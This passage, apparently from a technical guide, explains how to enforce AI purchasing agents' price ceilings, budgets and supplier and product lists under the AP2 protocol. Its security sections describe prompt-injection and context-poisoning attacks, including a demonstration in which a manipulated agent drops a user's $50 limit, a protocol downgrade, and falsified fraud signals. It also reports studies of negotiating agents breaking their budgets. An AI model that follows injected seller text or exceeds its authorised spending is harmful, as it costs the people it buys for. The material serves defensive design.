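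A buyer can avoid relying on the merchant by checking the deal before the agent signs it. AP2's advice to implementers suggests that deterministic code could verify each closed mandate before applying the agent's key. If the chair buyer puts its policy rule in that code and keeps the key away from the model, the model can't authorise the 30-chair order, whatever the merchant does. This seems the best arrangement for the buyer, because it runs the most important check itself and the merchant's check becomes a backup.

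Code that holds the key can also prevent duplicate orders. AP2 forbids an agent from using an open mandate for a second deal until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. But the agent's side is mostly responsible for following this rule, and other parties may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. If a seller persuades the model to order the chairs twice, the firm needs something other than the model to refuse the second signature.

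One company may also play several AP2 roles. A merchant can process its own payments or even act as the credential provider, for instance through a store wallet. A merchant that is the credential provider tests every constraint, including the maximum payment, even though it is the firm's counterparty. It also learns that maximum, which the firm wanted to keep private, and could use it in the next negotiation.

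### Adding a constraint

AP2 has no ready-made constraint for a warranty, a delivery date or automatic renewal. "Execution date" limits when the payment happens and has nothing to do with when the chairs arrive. Anyone can define a new constraint by supplying a unique type name, a schema (the fields it contains, including which ones the agent may withhold from a verifier) and an algorithm for evaluating it. A warranty constraint might be:

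```
type:      com.chairbuyer.minimum_warranty
schema:    months, a whole number that the agent may not withhold
evaluate:  checkout.warranty_months ≥ months
```

The merchant's checkout must also have a `warranty_months` field. AP2 doesn't specify what a checkout must contain, and the sample in its documentation states the return policy as the phrase "30-day returns".

A verifier that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failing, which is safer than skipping it. If the firm adds its warranty constraint before suppliers support it, the merchant should return an error instead of completing the purchase, which may then go back to the manager for direct approval.

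### AP2's security claim

AP2 assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so it requires implementers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker, including the user's own shopping agent. David C similarly advises planning for an attacker who has taken over the model. An injection may still lead the agent to a bad product, but AP2 claims that enforcing the constraints keeps the worst financial and logical effects "strictly bounded".

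The claim is reasonable if the constraints are correct and an honest party enforces them. A compromised agent can then do no worse than the worst deal the constraints allow. For the chair buyer, this might be 40 of the less suitable permitted chairs at exactly $300 each. The firm loses the benefit of negotiating, but it pays no more than $12,000 and receives chairs it was willing to buy.

But the bound depends on what the mandate contains. The agent drafts the mandate, including its own limits, even though AP2 treats it as a potential attacker. The only safeguard against a bad draft being validly signed is that the user must approve it on the Trusted Surface.

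### What happens before anyone signs

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026), a security analysis of AP2 v0.2, centers on this gap. The signatures protect a mandate once it exists, but they don't cover the product descriptions, tool results and messages the agent read while preparing it. An attacker can therefore influence the agent to produce a harmful mandate with a valid signature, without breaking the cryptography.

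The researchers divided an AP2 purchase into five phases and considered five ways to deploy the protocol, from a single agent on each side to a marketplace that hides many sellers behind one identity. They catalogued 48 threats and scored each with a formula that averages two numbers out of ten. One is a conventional severity score, and the other measures how far features of AI agents, such as autonomy and tool use, amplify the threat. They multiplied the average by 0.97 because the attacks were demonstrations rather than incidents in live systems. For poisoned context before signing, the result was:

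(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as High, and eight threats reached that band in at least one deployment:

- A seller or other outsider poisons the material that the agent reads before signing.
- An attacker manipulates the values that pass between the agent and its tools.
- A software update changes the prompt of a sub-agent, an agent that handles one part of the task, and so weakens its judgement.
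- An attacker makes the agent fall back to an older, weaker version of the protocol.
- A tool with a misleading name receives calls meant for another tool.
- A shared service can't tell which role is calling it and carries out a request that the caller had no right to make.
- A payment service that works for many merchants mixes up their data.
- The agent supplies false information about the risk of fraud.

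Because the formula averages the two numbers, it can rank a damaging but conventional attack below a milder one that depends on AI. Reuse of an old mandate, which can make a buyer pay twice, has a conventional severity of 8.9, higher than poisoned context, but the worked examples give it only 6.3 with single agents and 6.7 with several. The ratings seem fairly reproducible. Eight independent experts scored a sample of 25 threats, and their ratings gave the original severity band in 111 of 120 cases. The scores measure risk with no defences in place and don't estimate how often an attack would succeed.

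In the demonstration closest to a negotiation, a user asks an agent to buy one camera for at most $50. One of the agent's sub-agents is supposed to alert the user if a draft mandate goes beyond the request, but its altered prompt lets it accept deviations that the context seems to justify. The merchant claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the payee will become clear at checkout. The merchant's quote tool then returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent's software copies the range into the mandate and, since it has no payee to copy, writes no payee constraint.

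The user sees no warning and approves. The merchant signs a checkout for the same camera at $80, and every later check passes because the mandate they enforce no longer contains the user's limit.

In another demonstration, an attacker's merchant endpoint advertises the AP2 extension's address with the digit 1 in place of a letter l. An agent that doesn't compare addresses exactly accepts it and falls back to version 0.1, losing the newer protection against reused mandates. In a separate demonstration, a fraudster with a stolen card number runs a shopping agent that reports a low risk score and claims to have completed an extra identity check. The credential provider and payment processor trust this information because nobody verifies where it came from.

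Aviv and colleagues built their own testbed because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. Their attacks therefore show what can go wrong in an implementation with the stated weaknesses, but not how many implementations will have them. Their scanner for these threats missed context poisoning in every test run on the multi-agent version, so a buyer shouldn't count on a tool to find this problem.

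### How instructions become rules

A term such as "at most $300 a chair, all charges included" has to be translated into fields and numbers before code can enforce it. Under AP2, the shopping agent does this, and the specification doesn't prescribe how. Other systems have a model translate plain language into rules for a policy engine. Amazon's AgentCore Policy can generate Cedar rules from a written description. Progent, a 2025 research system that restricts agents' tool calls, can have a model write the rules for each request and revise them as the task proceeds. In both designs, deterministic code enforces the rules the model wrote.

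The firm should fix its rules before the negotiation starts. If a model drafts or revises them after reading the seller's text, that text can lead it to set an $80 limit. A model that has read only the firm's instructions may still misunderstand them, but the seller has had no chance to influence it. AP2's line-item constraint is a little harder to fix in advance, because it lists products by ID and somebody has to look the IDs up. If the agent finds them in the seller's catalogue, it reads the seller's text before the user has signed anything. The chair buyer can avoid this by taking the product codes from its own records.

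An honest translation can still get the unit wrong. AP2's documentation defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. For the budget constraint, the documentation shows a limit of 1000.00 and names the currency but doesn't state whether the figure is in dollars or cents. If the chair buyer's software writes 12,000, meaning dollars, and the verifier reads it as cents, the limit becomes $120 and the first order fails, so somebody notices. If the software writes 1,200,000, meaning cents, and the verifier reads it as dollars, the limit becomes $1.2 million and every proper order still passes, so the firm might discover the mistake only after a loss.

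The firm can look for such errors by running the finished rule on sample deals. An order for 40 chairs at $12,000 should pass, but 40 chairs at $12,000.01 or 39 chairs at $12,000 should fail. For each term in the mandate, the firm should include deals that violate it, because a rule that permits everything will pass any test made only of good orders. The tests need to be written by a person who knows what the mandate was meant to require, because the model that wrote the rule may repeat the same error in its tests.

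### When a constraint is missing

A verifier permits a deal if every constraint in the mandate passes:

permit(deal) = *c*₁(deal) and *c*₂(deal) and … and *c*ₙ(deal)

If the list of constraints is empty, none can fail, so the answer is always "permit". AP2 makes the list optional. An open mandate without one still has a signature and works only with the right agent's key, but it may place no limit on the price, the seller or the goods.

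A missing constraint is harder to catch than a faulty one. If the agent misspells a constraint's type, the verifier doesn't recognise it and must reject the deal. An "allowed merchants" constraint with no merchants disclosed also fails. But if the agent leaves out the whole constraint, the verifier has nothing to test and cannot detect that the user wanted a limit. The missing payee in the camera attack is an example. The catalogue of 48 threats also includes an agent that fills gaps in the user's instructions without asking, and so produces a mandate that is too broad.

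Policy engines have a related weakness. Cedar blocks every action by default, but a rule that permits `accept_offer` without conditions permits every offer.

The chair buyer can guard against this with another deterministic check, which runs before the Trusted Surface signs:

```
refuse to sign unless
       the Checkout Mandate has  line_items
  and  the Payment Mandate has   amount_range, allowed_payees and reference
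  and  amount_range.max  ≤  the firm's own figure
```

Aviv and colleagues recommend something similar, in which the Trusted Surface displays the exact maximum and states when the payee is unrestricted. It rejects a maximum above the user's limit, and it rejects a missing payee restriction unless the user has explicitly agreed to it. The comparison in the last line needs a figure that didn't come from the agent. The purchasing manager could enter the $12,000 in a form the agent can't edit, and the Trusted Surface could read it from there.

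## Price ceilings and budgets

The chair buyer's ceiling covers everything the firm will pay for the order. For *q* chairs at a unit price of *p*, that is:

total = *q* × *p* + tax + shipping + fees − discounts

The code permits the order only if it passes two comparisons:

total ≤ *q* × 300

spent + pending + total ≤ 12,000

"Spent" is the money the firm has committed to confirmed orders. "Pending" is the money it may come to owe because the agent has sent an acceptance that is still unconfirmed or made an offer that a seller can still accept. Simpler versions of these checks fail in several ways, some of which can happen even when every seller is honest.

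### Working out what an order costs

Suppose a supplier quotes $285 a chair for 40 chairs, and the code checks that price against a limit of $300 a chair. The quote passes. The invoice then adds $684 in tax and $480 for shipping and subtracts a $200 discount, for a total of $12,364, or $309.10 a chair. The firm should therefore check the total and have the supplier sign a maximum total charge. If some charge is still unknown, the code has to use the highest amount that charge could reach.

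In the main example of *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), a travel agency's AI agent arranges a family's trip with a budget of 2,000 euros. The budget counts commitments, not payments made so far, and the amount in each booking caps what the hotel can charge, fees included. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the budget will still hold whatever the hotel answers, and a small program checks the proof. The agent can still choose how much to spend on each night. For a plain budget, an ordinary comparison should protect the family just as well, so the proofs are more useful for complicated terms.

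Discounts need care because they are the only part of the formula that lowers the total. A seller could list a $1,000 rebate that the firm receives only if it orders again next year. The code should subtract only discounts that the seller has already taken off the signed total. It should also reject negative quantities and charges, which would work as hidden discounts.

A currency error can be larger than any fee. If the code ignores the currency, an offer of 295 euros a chair passes a $300 ceiling, but at $1.10 to the euro the chair costs $324.50. The simplest fix is to reject any offer that isn't in dollars. If the firm wants to buy abroad, the code needs an exchange rate from a source that neither the model nor the seller controls, plus some margin for rate changes before payment and the bank's conversion fee.

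The first payment on a subscription may be a small part of the commitment. Suppose a supplier offers a one-year maintenance plan at $20 for the first month and $90 for each month after that. A check on the amount due today would test only $20, but the firm is committing to 20 + 11 × 90 = $1,010. The code should therefore add up every payment over the committed term. A contract with no end date has no total to test. The code can reject it, or count the payments up to the earliest date the firm can leave, plus any cancellation charge. That figure is right only if somebody cancels on time.

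### Orders that pass one at a time

Now suppose the firm also requires the purchasing manager's approval for any order above $5,000. A seller who wants to avoid this review can suggest four $2,900 orders of ten chairs each. Every order is below the threshold, and the $11,600 total is within the budget, so neither limit blocks them. The firm's software can prevent this by giving each purchasing need its own ID and applying the threshold to the sum of all orders under that ID. The agent must not be able to create new IDs, or it could split the purchase again.

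People split orders too. US government employees use purchase cards for small purchases, and federal rules forbid them to split a larger purchase to stay under the limit. A card that checks one payment at a time can't enforce that rule, so enforcement depends on people reviewing the records. Those reviews have often been weak. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated in *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008) that nearly 41% of card transactions lacked evidence of proper authorisation or of an independent check that the goods had arrived. For purchases above $2,500, the usual limit at the time, the figure was 48%. These figures don't show how common splitting was, but a reviewer who can't establish who authorised a purchase will struggle to show that someone split it.

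Adding up earlier orders isn't enough if two orders run at the same time. Suppose two of the firm's agents are negotiating with different suppliers. Each reads that $12,000 remains, each accepts an offer of $11,600, and the firm owes $23,200. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that the records may look correct afterwards. If two branches of a system both read a remaining budget of 1, spend 1 and write back 0, the final balance is 0 even though the system has spent 2.

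The repair is to check the budget and reserve the money in one step that no other order can interrupt:

```
lock the budget record
   if spent + pending + total ≤ budget
      then add total to pending, and permit
      otherwise deny
unlock the budget record
```

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this kind of failure on another type of spending, the fees that agent systems pay to model providers. Several agents drawing on a shared budget overspent in all 30 trials without a lock and in none of 30 trials with a properly locked counter. Khan also collected 63 confirmed overruns from public reports about 21 software frameworks. Such failures therefore recur in real systems, but these reports can't establish how often, because Khan searched for failures.

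A firm could instead divide the money in advance and give each chair agent $6,000. This prevents double spending without a shared record, but neither agent could then buy 40 chairs at $290. Reservations also tie up money that other orders could use. Khan's default method had to estimate the cost of each model call beforehand and reserved four to six times the actual amount. A signed quote for chairs avoids most of that excess.

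The code also needs a rule for when to release reserved money. Suppose the agent accepts an offer of $11,600 and the supplier's system doesn't reply for an hour. If the code releases the money and the agent buys elsewhere, the supplier may still have processed the acceptance. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* shows that no waiting time solves this, because the buyer can't tell a failed order from one whose confirmation is late. The code should hold the money until the supplier confirms that no order exists and that a delayed message can't create one.

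The principal may lower the limit during the negotiation. If the firm cuts its ceiling from $300 to $280, the code has to use the new figure at the next binding step, just as it has to use the current list of approved suppliers. The firm also has to withdraw any of the agent's earlier offers above $280. If the firm has given another company a signed mandate with the old figure, it needs to be able to revoke the mandate or to have set a short expiry.

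### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stockbrokers faced these problems before AI agents did. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have checks that block certain orders before they reach the market. The checks must block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that look like errors because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself.

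On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and an old, unused function on that server became active. While handling 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders to the market. The function had once used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved that counter years earlier and hadn't retested the function.

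Knight's program sent orders without accounting for the ones it had already sent. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but it hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders, so staff had to notice the problem on a monitoring screen. A company buying chairs through an AI agent makes the same mistake if its software only emails the purchasing manager after the agent goes over budget, instead of blocking the purchase.

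### What a ceiling guarantees

Suppose a fair price for the chairs is $240 and a seller has completely won over the agent. The most the firm can overpay is:

40 × ($300 − $240) = $2,400

The bound holds however clever the seller is or weak the model is, but only if the goods and terms stay fixed. If the seller substitutes chairs worth $150, the loss can reach $6,000, and if no chairs arrive, it can reach $12,000. Other checks must therefore fix the supplier, product, quantity and warranty for the ceiling to limit losses this tightly. The bound also doesn't cover the loss from buying nothing, which matters if a manipulated agent turns down a good offer.

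The ceiling does not help the firm get a better price within the limit. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the range between the seller's cost and the buyer's budget a buying agent kept for its principal when it reached a deal. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with its reasoning set to high, kept 44% against a neutral seller and 1.6% against a seller instructed to refuse nearly every offer. If the chair seller's cost were $240, those results would correspond to prices of about $274 and $299, both of which pass the check.

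A model can also stay within its limit and still bargain badly. In the benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, the small model GPT-4o-mini committed no critical violations, a category that includes deals beyond the agent's reservation value. But it reached agreement in only about half of the negotiations where a deal was possible and captured 19% of the available gains. A fixed rule that gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer captured 39%.

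### How often models exceed their limits without a check

Several experiments have relied on the model to keep to its price limit, so their results show what a firm risks by relying on the prompt. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate as buyers and sellers, each paired with every model including itself. The goods were 50 real products from electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's prompt gave it a budget and told it to reject any deal above that. The researchers tested each product at five budget levels, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the estimated wholesale price.

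Liu and colleagues tested buyers on 128 products, four times each, and counted offers above the budget. Zhang and colleagues also recorded broken price limits in their benchmark.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, set a limit that was harder to check. Their agents negotiated a quantity and a payment for goods with uncertain demand, and the prompt told them not to accept a contract with negative expected profit. The buyer therefore had to calculate whether a contract was within its limit. The study covered nine models and 9,840 negotiations, and it deliberately left out the approval rules and verification systems that companies use.

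*ComboShoppingBench* (2026) involves no bargaining. It tests 22 agent configurations on 291 shopping tasks in which the agent fills a basket and applies coupons.

| Test | What counts as a violation | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Buyer accepts a deal above its budget | 0.36% (GPT-4o-mini) | 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Liu and colleagues | Buyer offers more than its budget | 0.00% (GPT-5.4 with high reasoning; DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking) | 25.39% (Qwen3-30B without thinking) |
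| Zhang and colleagues | Agent breaks its price limit or another critical rule | 0.00% (seven models) | 2.06% (Qwen3.6-Plus) |
| Liang and Xu | A party accepts an expected loss | 0.0% (strongest tier) | 19.2% (weakest tier) |
| *ComboShoppingBench* | Basket breaks a stated cap | 15% on average over all configurations | 15% on average over all configurations |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the tests count different things, but stronger models generally did better, and the best often had no violations. As with Anderson's tiger teams, a test without failures doesn't prove that the limit will hold. Liu and colleagues included sellers who pressured the buyer by begging or insulting it, but none who sent forged instructions.

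In Zhu and colleagues' test, buyers broke their budgets only when the budget was below the retail price. A successful trial with a generous limit is therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep to its budget, because ordinary deals already fit within the limit and the agent may never have had to refuse one.

Models also seem to make more mistakes when they have to do arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini had almost no violations in the tests by Zhu and Zhang and their colleagues, where it only had to compare a price with a stated figure. In Liang and Xu's test, at least one party accepted an expected loss in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations. Across all models, most of the bad deals came from buyers who overestimated their revenue. The settings differ in other ways, so the calculation may not explain the whole gap. But a firm has little reason to leave sums to a model when code can add the charges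 and compare the total with the limit.

Results can also change sharply with how a task is set up. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) measured breaches of position limits, which cap how much of an asset an agent may hold. The breach rate ranged from 2% to 94% across eight models in one of the paper's three intent settings, and was zero for all eight in another. A model that keeps to its limit in one setting may therefore not do so in the next, though position limits differ from purchase budgets.

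Training can reduce budget violations without eliminating them. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3-30B buyer with a severe penalty for offering more than its budget, and its violation rate fell from 10.35% to 0.10%. Code that compared each offer with the budget would have blocked the remaining violations.

The wording of a spending limit affects how it should be coded. In *ComboShoppingBench*, agents met 85% of caps but only 49% of requests to spend "around" a given amount, often because they spent too little. If a principal wants to spend about $12,000, the rule needs a lower bound as well as an upper one.

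### Tight and generous ceilings

A lower ceiling reduces how much a manipulated agent can lose. At $260 a chair, the possible overpayment falls from $2,400 to $800. But it also rules out deals the firm would have wanted. If the lowest prices the three approved suppliers would accept are $235, $262 and $290, a $260 ceiling leaves the firm with one supplier, and with none if that supplier is out of stock.

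Another drawback of generous ceilings is that models tend to bargain less when they have more to spend. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the average discount from the retail price fell as the budget rose, with a gap of almost 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest averages. Part of that gap probably arises because a buyer with a low budget can't agree to a high price without overspending. But the researchers also saw buyers with large budgets accept a seller's price as soon as it came under the limit, despite instructions to get the lowest price possible.

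Liu and colleagues give an example of the same habit, in which an untrained buyer model treated its budget as its target price. It had a budget of $56 for a beauty product listed at $70. It opened at $50, and when the seller asked for $60, it went straight to $56. After training, the model opened at $10 for the same product and bought it for $30.

The firm can respond by giving the model a lower target than the ceiling in the code. The prompt might set a target of $245 while the code enforces $300. The agent then has a reason to keep bargaining, and the code still blocks any price above $300 if the agent gives in. But an agent that treats $245 as its limit may walk away from a good offer at $255. None of these experiments tested this arrangement, so the firm would have to try it on its own purchases.

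Some buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment even paid more than the retail price, although both sides knew that price. This happened mostly with the largest budgets, often after the seller asked for the buyer's budget and the buyer disclosed it. A firm with a reliable source for list prices can prevent this by having the code reject any price above the ceiling or the list price, whichever is lower.

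### Whether a hard limit improves the bargain

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and conflict, gave a reason to think a price ceiling could win a better price as well as limit losses. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he considers a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Simply saying so isn't convincing, but the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet and would accept $16,000 does best to sell at that price.

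Schelling noted that an agent whose instructions are hard to change can have the same effect, provided the other side can see this. Fixed code seems well suited to the purpose. Suppose the chair buyer would pay $300 but limits its agent to $255, and the seller would accept $240. If the seller is sure that the agent can't exceed $255, the seller gains nothing by arguing for $290.

Proving the limit to the seller helps only if the limit is below the firm's true reservation value. Proof that the agent can pay exactly $300 would mostly invite an offer at $300. The seller must also believe that the firm won't raise the limit. A signed mandate shows that the agent can't pay more under that mandate, but the firm could sign another one tomorrow. If the agent can ask the purchasing manager for a higher limit, the seller may simply wait for it to ask. A firm that makes its limit irrevocable loses the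 deal if the seller's lowest price is $262. The seller can also commit to a price, and if the two commitments are incompatible, there is no sale.

Liang and Xu suggest that checks on a contract's profitability could act as credible commitments, but they leave this to future research, and their experiments had no such checks. They found that a publicly known setting can strongly affect the outcome. Each agent's prompt stated how much value both sides lost with every round of delay, and these patience figures accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that the experimental design explained. In negotiations between two GPT-5 models, buyers received about 67% of the gains when they were more patient and about 26% when sellers were. This makes it plausible that agents would respond to a visible spending limit, though patience and a spending limit work differently.

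The larger discounts that Zhu and colleagues observed at low budgets don't test Schelling's argument either, because the sellers weren't told the budget and nothing prevented the buyers from exceeding it. A proper test would give the same buyer the same limit in three conditions: in its prompt only, in code that the seller doesn't know about, and in code that the seller can verify. None of these studies made that comparison, so a firm should set its ceiling to control losses and not count on a gain in bargaining power.

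## Approved counterparties and permitted items

The $300 ceiling limits the firm's losses only if an approved supplier delivers the permitted chairs. Code enforces the mandate's two lists by looking up the seller's identifier on one and the product's identifier on the other. The lookup is easy, but each identifier must belong to only one seller or product. The check will accept an impostor who uses an approved identifier and reject an approved supplier that uses a new one.

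### Identifying the seller

Suppose one of the three approved suppliers is a company called Alder Seating. The firm could list it in several ways:

| Identifier | What it identifies | Who assigns it | How the wrong seller can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade name | A brand | The seller | It types the approved name |
| Merchant category code | A type of business | The bank that processes the seller's card payments | It is in the same line of business |
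| Bank account | The destination of the money | The account holder's bank | It gets the firm to replace the account number on file |
| Legal-entity identifier | One registered company | An accredited issuer | It quotes another company's code |
| Cryptographic key | Whoever holds the matching private key | The holder generates it | It steals the private key, or gets its own key onto the list |

An exact comparison rejects lookalikes such as "Alder Seatings", which a model might overlook. But a fraudster can also type "Alder Seating" correctly.

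A legal-entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that distinguishes a company from others with similar names, including its own parent and sister companies. Anyone can look up a company's LEI in a public database, so a fraudster can quote Alder's. The LEI therefore identifies the company named in an offer but doesn't prove that the company made the offer.

The seller's signature on the checkout can provide that proof. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), a specification for online checkouts that use AP2, sellers publish the public keys for verifying their signatures at a standard address on their websites. But if the buyer's code takes the website address from the offer, a fraudster at `a1der-seating.example` can pass the check by signing with their own valid key. The firm should record Alder's real web address when it approves the company and fetch keys only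 from there.

A list of approved bank accounts controls where the money goes, but suppliers sometimes change banks. In a common fraud, someone writes to a customer in a supplier's name and gives new payment details. One convincing message may be enough to get the fraudster's account onto the list, so an employee should confirm any change by calling a number the firm already has. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), 57% of surveyed chief financial officers said they require two approvals or a callback for outgoing payments. Banks in the UK and the euro area also compare the payee's name with the name on the account, but this helps less if the fraudster has registered a company with a lookalike name.

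For the chair buyer, the best entry combines three identifiers. The LEI specifies which company must sign the contract, the web address leads to the keys that verify its signature, and the account number specifies where the payment goes. The trade name can stay in the register for people to read, but the check shouldn't rely on it.

### Name matching in sanctions screening

Banks have long checked the names of customers and payees against government sanctions lists of people and companies they may not deal with. Their screening software can't rely on exact matches, because a listed company can alter its name slightly and names from other alphabets have several accepted spellings, such as "Gaddafi", "Qaddafi" and "Kadhafi". The software therefore scores how similar two names are and raises an alert when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. An employee then compares other details, such as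 addresses and dates of birth.

One simple score uses *d*, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one name into the other:

similarity = 1 − *d* / (length of the longer name)

"Alter Seating", an unrelated company, differs from "Alder Seating" by one character out of 13, so it scores 1 − 1/13, or 92%. Suppose Alder also trades as "Alder Office Seating". That name is 20 characters long, seven more than "Alder Seating", so it scores only 1 − 7/20, or 65%. Any threshold low enough to accept Alder's other name would also accept the unrelated company.

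Loose matching also produces many false alerts, because very few of the names checked are on the list. Suppose the software catches every sanctioned company and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If one of 10,000 suppliers is sanctioned, the software raises one correct alert and about 200 false ones. A bank may accept that workload because a missed match could mean paying a sanctioned company.

A false match on an approved-supplier list does more harm than one on a list of sellers to avoid, because it sends the order to a seller the firm hasn't approved. The firm should therefore match names loosely when it screens for sellers it must avoid, but require an exact match for approved suppliers.

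Even perfect name matching would miss some sanctioned companies. US sanctions apply to a company if sanctioned parties own at least half of it, even if its name isn't on the list. A bank needs ownership data to find these companies.

### Affiliates, franchises and marketplaces

For an approved-supplier list, the firm usually wants the opposite rule, that approving one company doesn't approve its affiliates. Suppose the firm approved Alder Seating after examining its finances and its record on warranty claims. A sister company, Alder Export, has the same logo and website but is a separate legal entity, so Alder Seating generally wouldn't have to honour Alder Export's warranties. Checking the LEI would admit only the company the firm examined, whereas checking the brand or website would admit both.

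Card payments often identify the brand but not the company behind it. Visa's *Merchant Data Standards Manual* (2025) requires the name that cardholders would recognise. A franchised hamburger restaurant that uses the chain's branding therefore appears under the chain's name, and a perfume company that sells its own stock from a department store counter appears under the store's name. The name field holds 25 characters, so longer names are abbreviated.

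Online marketplaces create a larger gap. One of Visa's examples is a site for sheep farmers where several hundred sellers offer goods and a customer can pay several of them in one transaction. The site handles the payments, and the card record may show only the site's name. If the chair buyer approves a marketplace because one good supplier sells there, a check on that name also approves every other seller on the site. The firm needs a separate field for the seller, with a value that comes from the marketplace and not from the seller's own product page.

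AP2's *Checkout Mandate* requires each merchant entry to have an ID and a name and allows it to include a website, but the specification's own example of an allowed-merchants list omits the IDs. The test requires the merchant to be "present" in the list without stating which fields must match, so one verifier might compare whole entries while another compares only names. A firm that relies on this constraint should find out which method its verifier uses.

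### Identifying the chairs

Sellers write their own free-text descriptions, and one such as "black ergonomic mesh chair" fits thousands of products. *Verifiable Intent*, agent-intent's published description of the framework that Mastercard contributed to the FIDO Alliance, treats quantitative constraints as machine-enforceable and descriptive fields as informational only.

A stock number, or SKU, is more precise. It identifies one entry in one seller's catalogue, so the firm needs a separate number for each supplier. The seller can also reassign the number to a different chair at any time.

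A global product code, such as the number printed under a barcode, comes from the brand owner and is the same at every shop, so the firm can copy it from the manufacturer's records without consulting the seller. AP2 accepts any item ID and notes that it will often be the SKU. Its test compares the ID and ignores the title, so a seller can get a different chair through by giving it the approved number, but not by giving it only the approved name.

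Suppose the firm has permitted a chair called the K1, and Alder offers the K2 as its "successor". A search for "K1" in the description would accept "K2, the new version of the K1". The K2 should have its own product code, so checking that code against the permitted list would reject it. The K2 may be better, or it may have a cheaper mechanism and a shorter life. The check can't determine which, so the agent has to order a K1 or ask the purchasing manager to add the K2 to the list.

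The product code gives less protection against refurbished chairs, because a used K1 may still carry the code from its original box. If a new K1 costs $285 and a refurbished one is worth $140, a seller who passes off 40 refurbished chairs as new gains $5,800. The firm needs a separate field for condition and a signed statement from the seller that the chairs are new.

Sellers can also bundle an accessory with an item under its approved stock number. Say Alder redefines the number for a $250 chair to include a $45 floor mat. The order still shows 40 units of a permitted item, and the $295 price is below the ceiling, but the firm pays $1,800 for mats it didn't ask for. AP2's test rejects a mat listed on an additional line, but it can't detect one included under the approved number. A seller could add a service plan the same way, including one that renews automatically.

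A change in pack size can do even more damage. Suppose the approved number referred to a carton of two chairs, and the agent orders 20 cartons for $11,600, or $290 a chair. If the seller now packs one chair per carton under the same number, the firm receives 20 chairs at $580 each. Barcode rules normally require a new code when the pack size changes, but a seller can edit its own stock numbers freely.

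A safer rule states what each pack contains:

```
permit only if
       item.product_code  is in  permitted_models
  and  item.condition     =  "new"
  and  item.packs × item.chairs_per_pack  =  40
  and  item.other_contents  is empty
```

The seller has to sign these fields, since the code takes them from the offer. A dishonest seller could still ship the wrong chairs, but the firm would have a signed document to support its claim.

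The firm should also decide whether the order may mix the two permitted models. AP2's documentation is unclear about this. The suggested matching method would accept 25 chairs of one model and 15 of the other, but the field's description allows only one of the acceptable items. If the chairs have to match, the firm can add a rule that every line must have the same product code.

### Rules about categories

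A firm that buys many kinds of furniture may not want to list every product, and could permit "office furniture" instead. Code can enforce that rule exactly, but the important decision, whether a gaming chair, a floor mat or a coffee machine with a cabinet counts as office furniture, is made before the code runs. If the seller chooses the label, it can label the coffee machine "furniture", and if a model chooses, the seller's description can influence it.

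Card payments already carry a merchant category code, a four-digit number for the seller's type of business. Visa's rules let a seller with several lines of business use the code for the one with the highest sales, so a shop that mostly sells books but also sells music CDs is coded as a bookshop for every purchase. A card limited to furniture shops would therefore work for buying a television from a furniture shop that stocks a few. It might also be declined for a suitable chair from a marketplace, because Visa has a separate code for marketplaces that sell several kinds of goods.

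The label can also be wrong or inconsistent. Fiserv's *Merchants Category Codes* notes that the banks that process sellers' card payments can categorise sellers differently under the same international standard. Zmuda's *Seeing like a network* gives an example from Increase, which provides card-payment software. Electric-vehicle charging stations once had no code of their own, and some banks filed them under utilities. A delivery company that limited its drivers' cards to fuel would then have blocked legitimate payments. Charging stations now have a code, but a station owner has little reason to get the bank to switch to it.

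Zmuda advises treating the merchant category code as "a strong hint rather than a verdict". It is more useful for excluding sellers than for approving them. Ramp's *Limits & restrictions* lists 13 categories in which its agent cards don't work, including betting, dating services and securities brokers. A chair buyer can block casinos without excluding any seller it needs, even if the code occasionally misses a casino.

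Newer bank transfers can carry a purpose code stating why the payer is sending the money. Zmuda sees this as a move from classifying the seller to classifying the intent. But the payer's side supplies the code. If the agent's model fills it in, a seller could persuade the model to record the coffee machine as furniture.

A category rule is most reliable when the firm assigns a category to each product code before the negotiation. Fixed code can then check the category without consulting anyone. But this turns the rule back into a list of products, and any new product has to wait until an employee classifies it.

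### Lists on cards and wallets

Card providers' documents show that the available identifiers vary a good deal:

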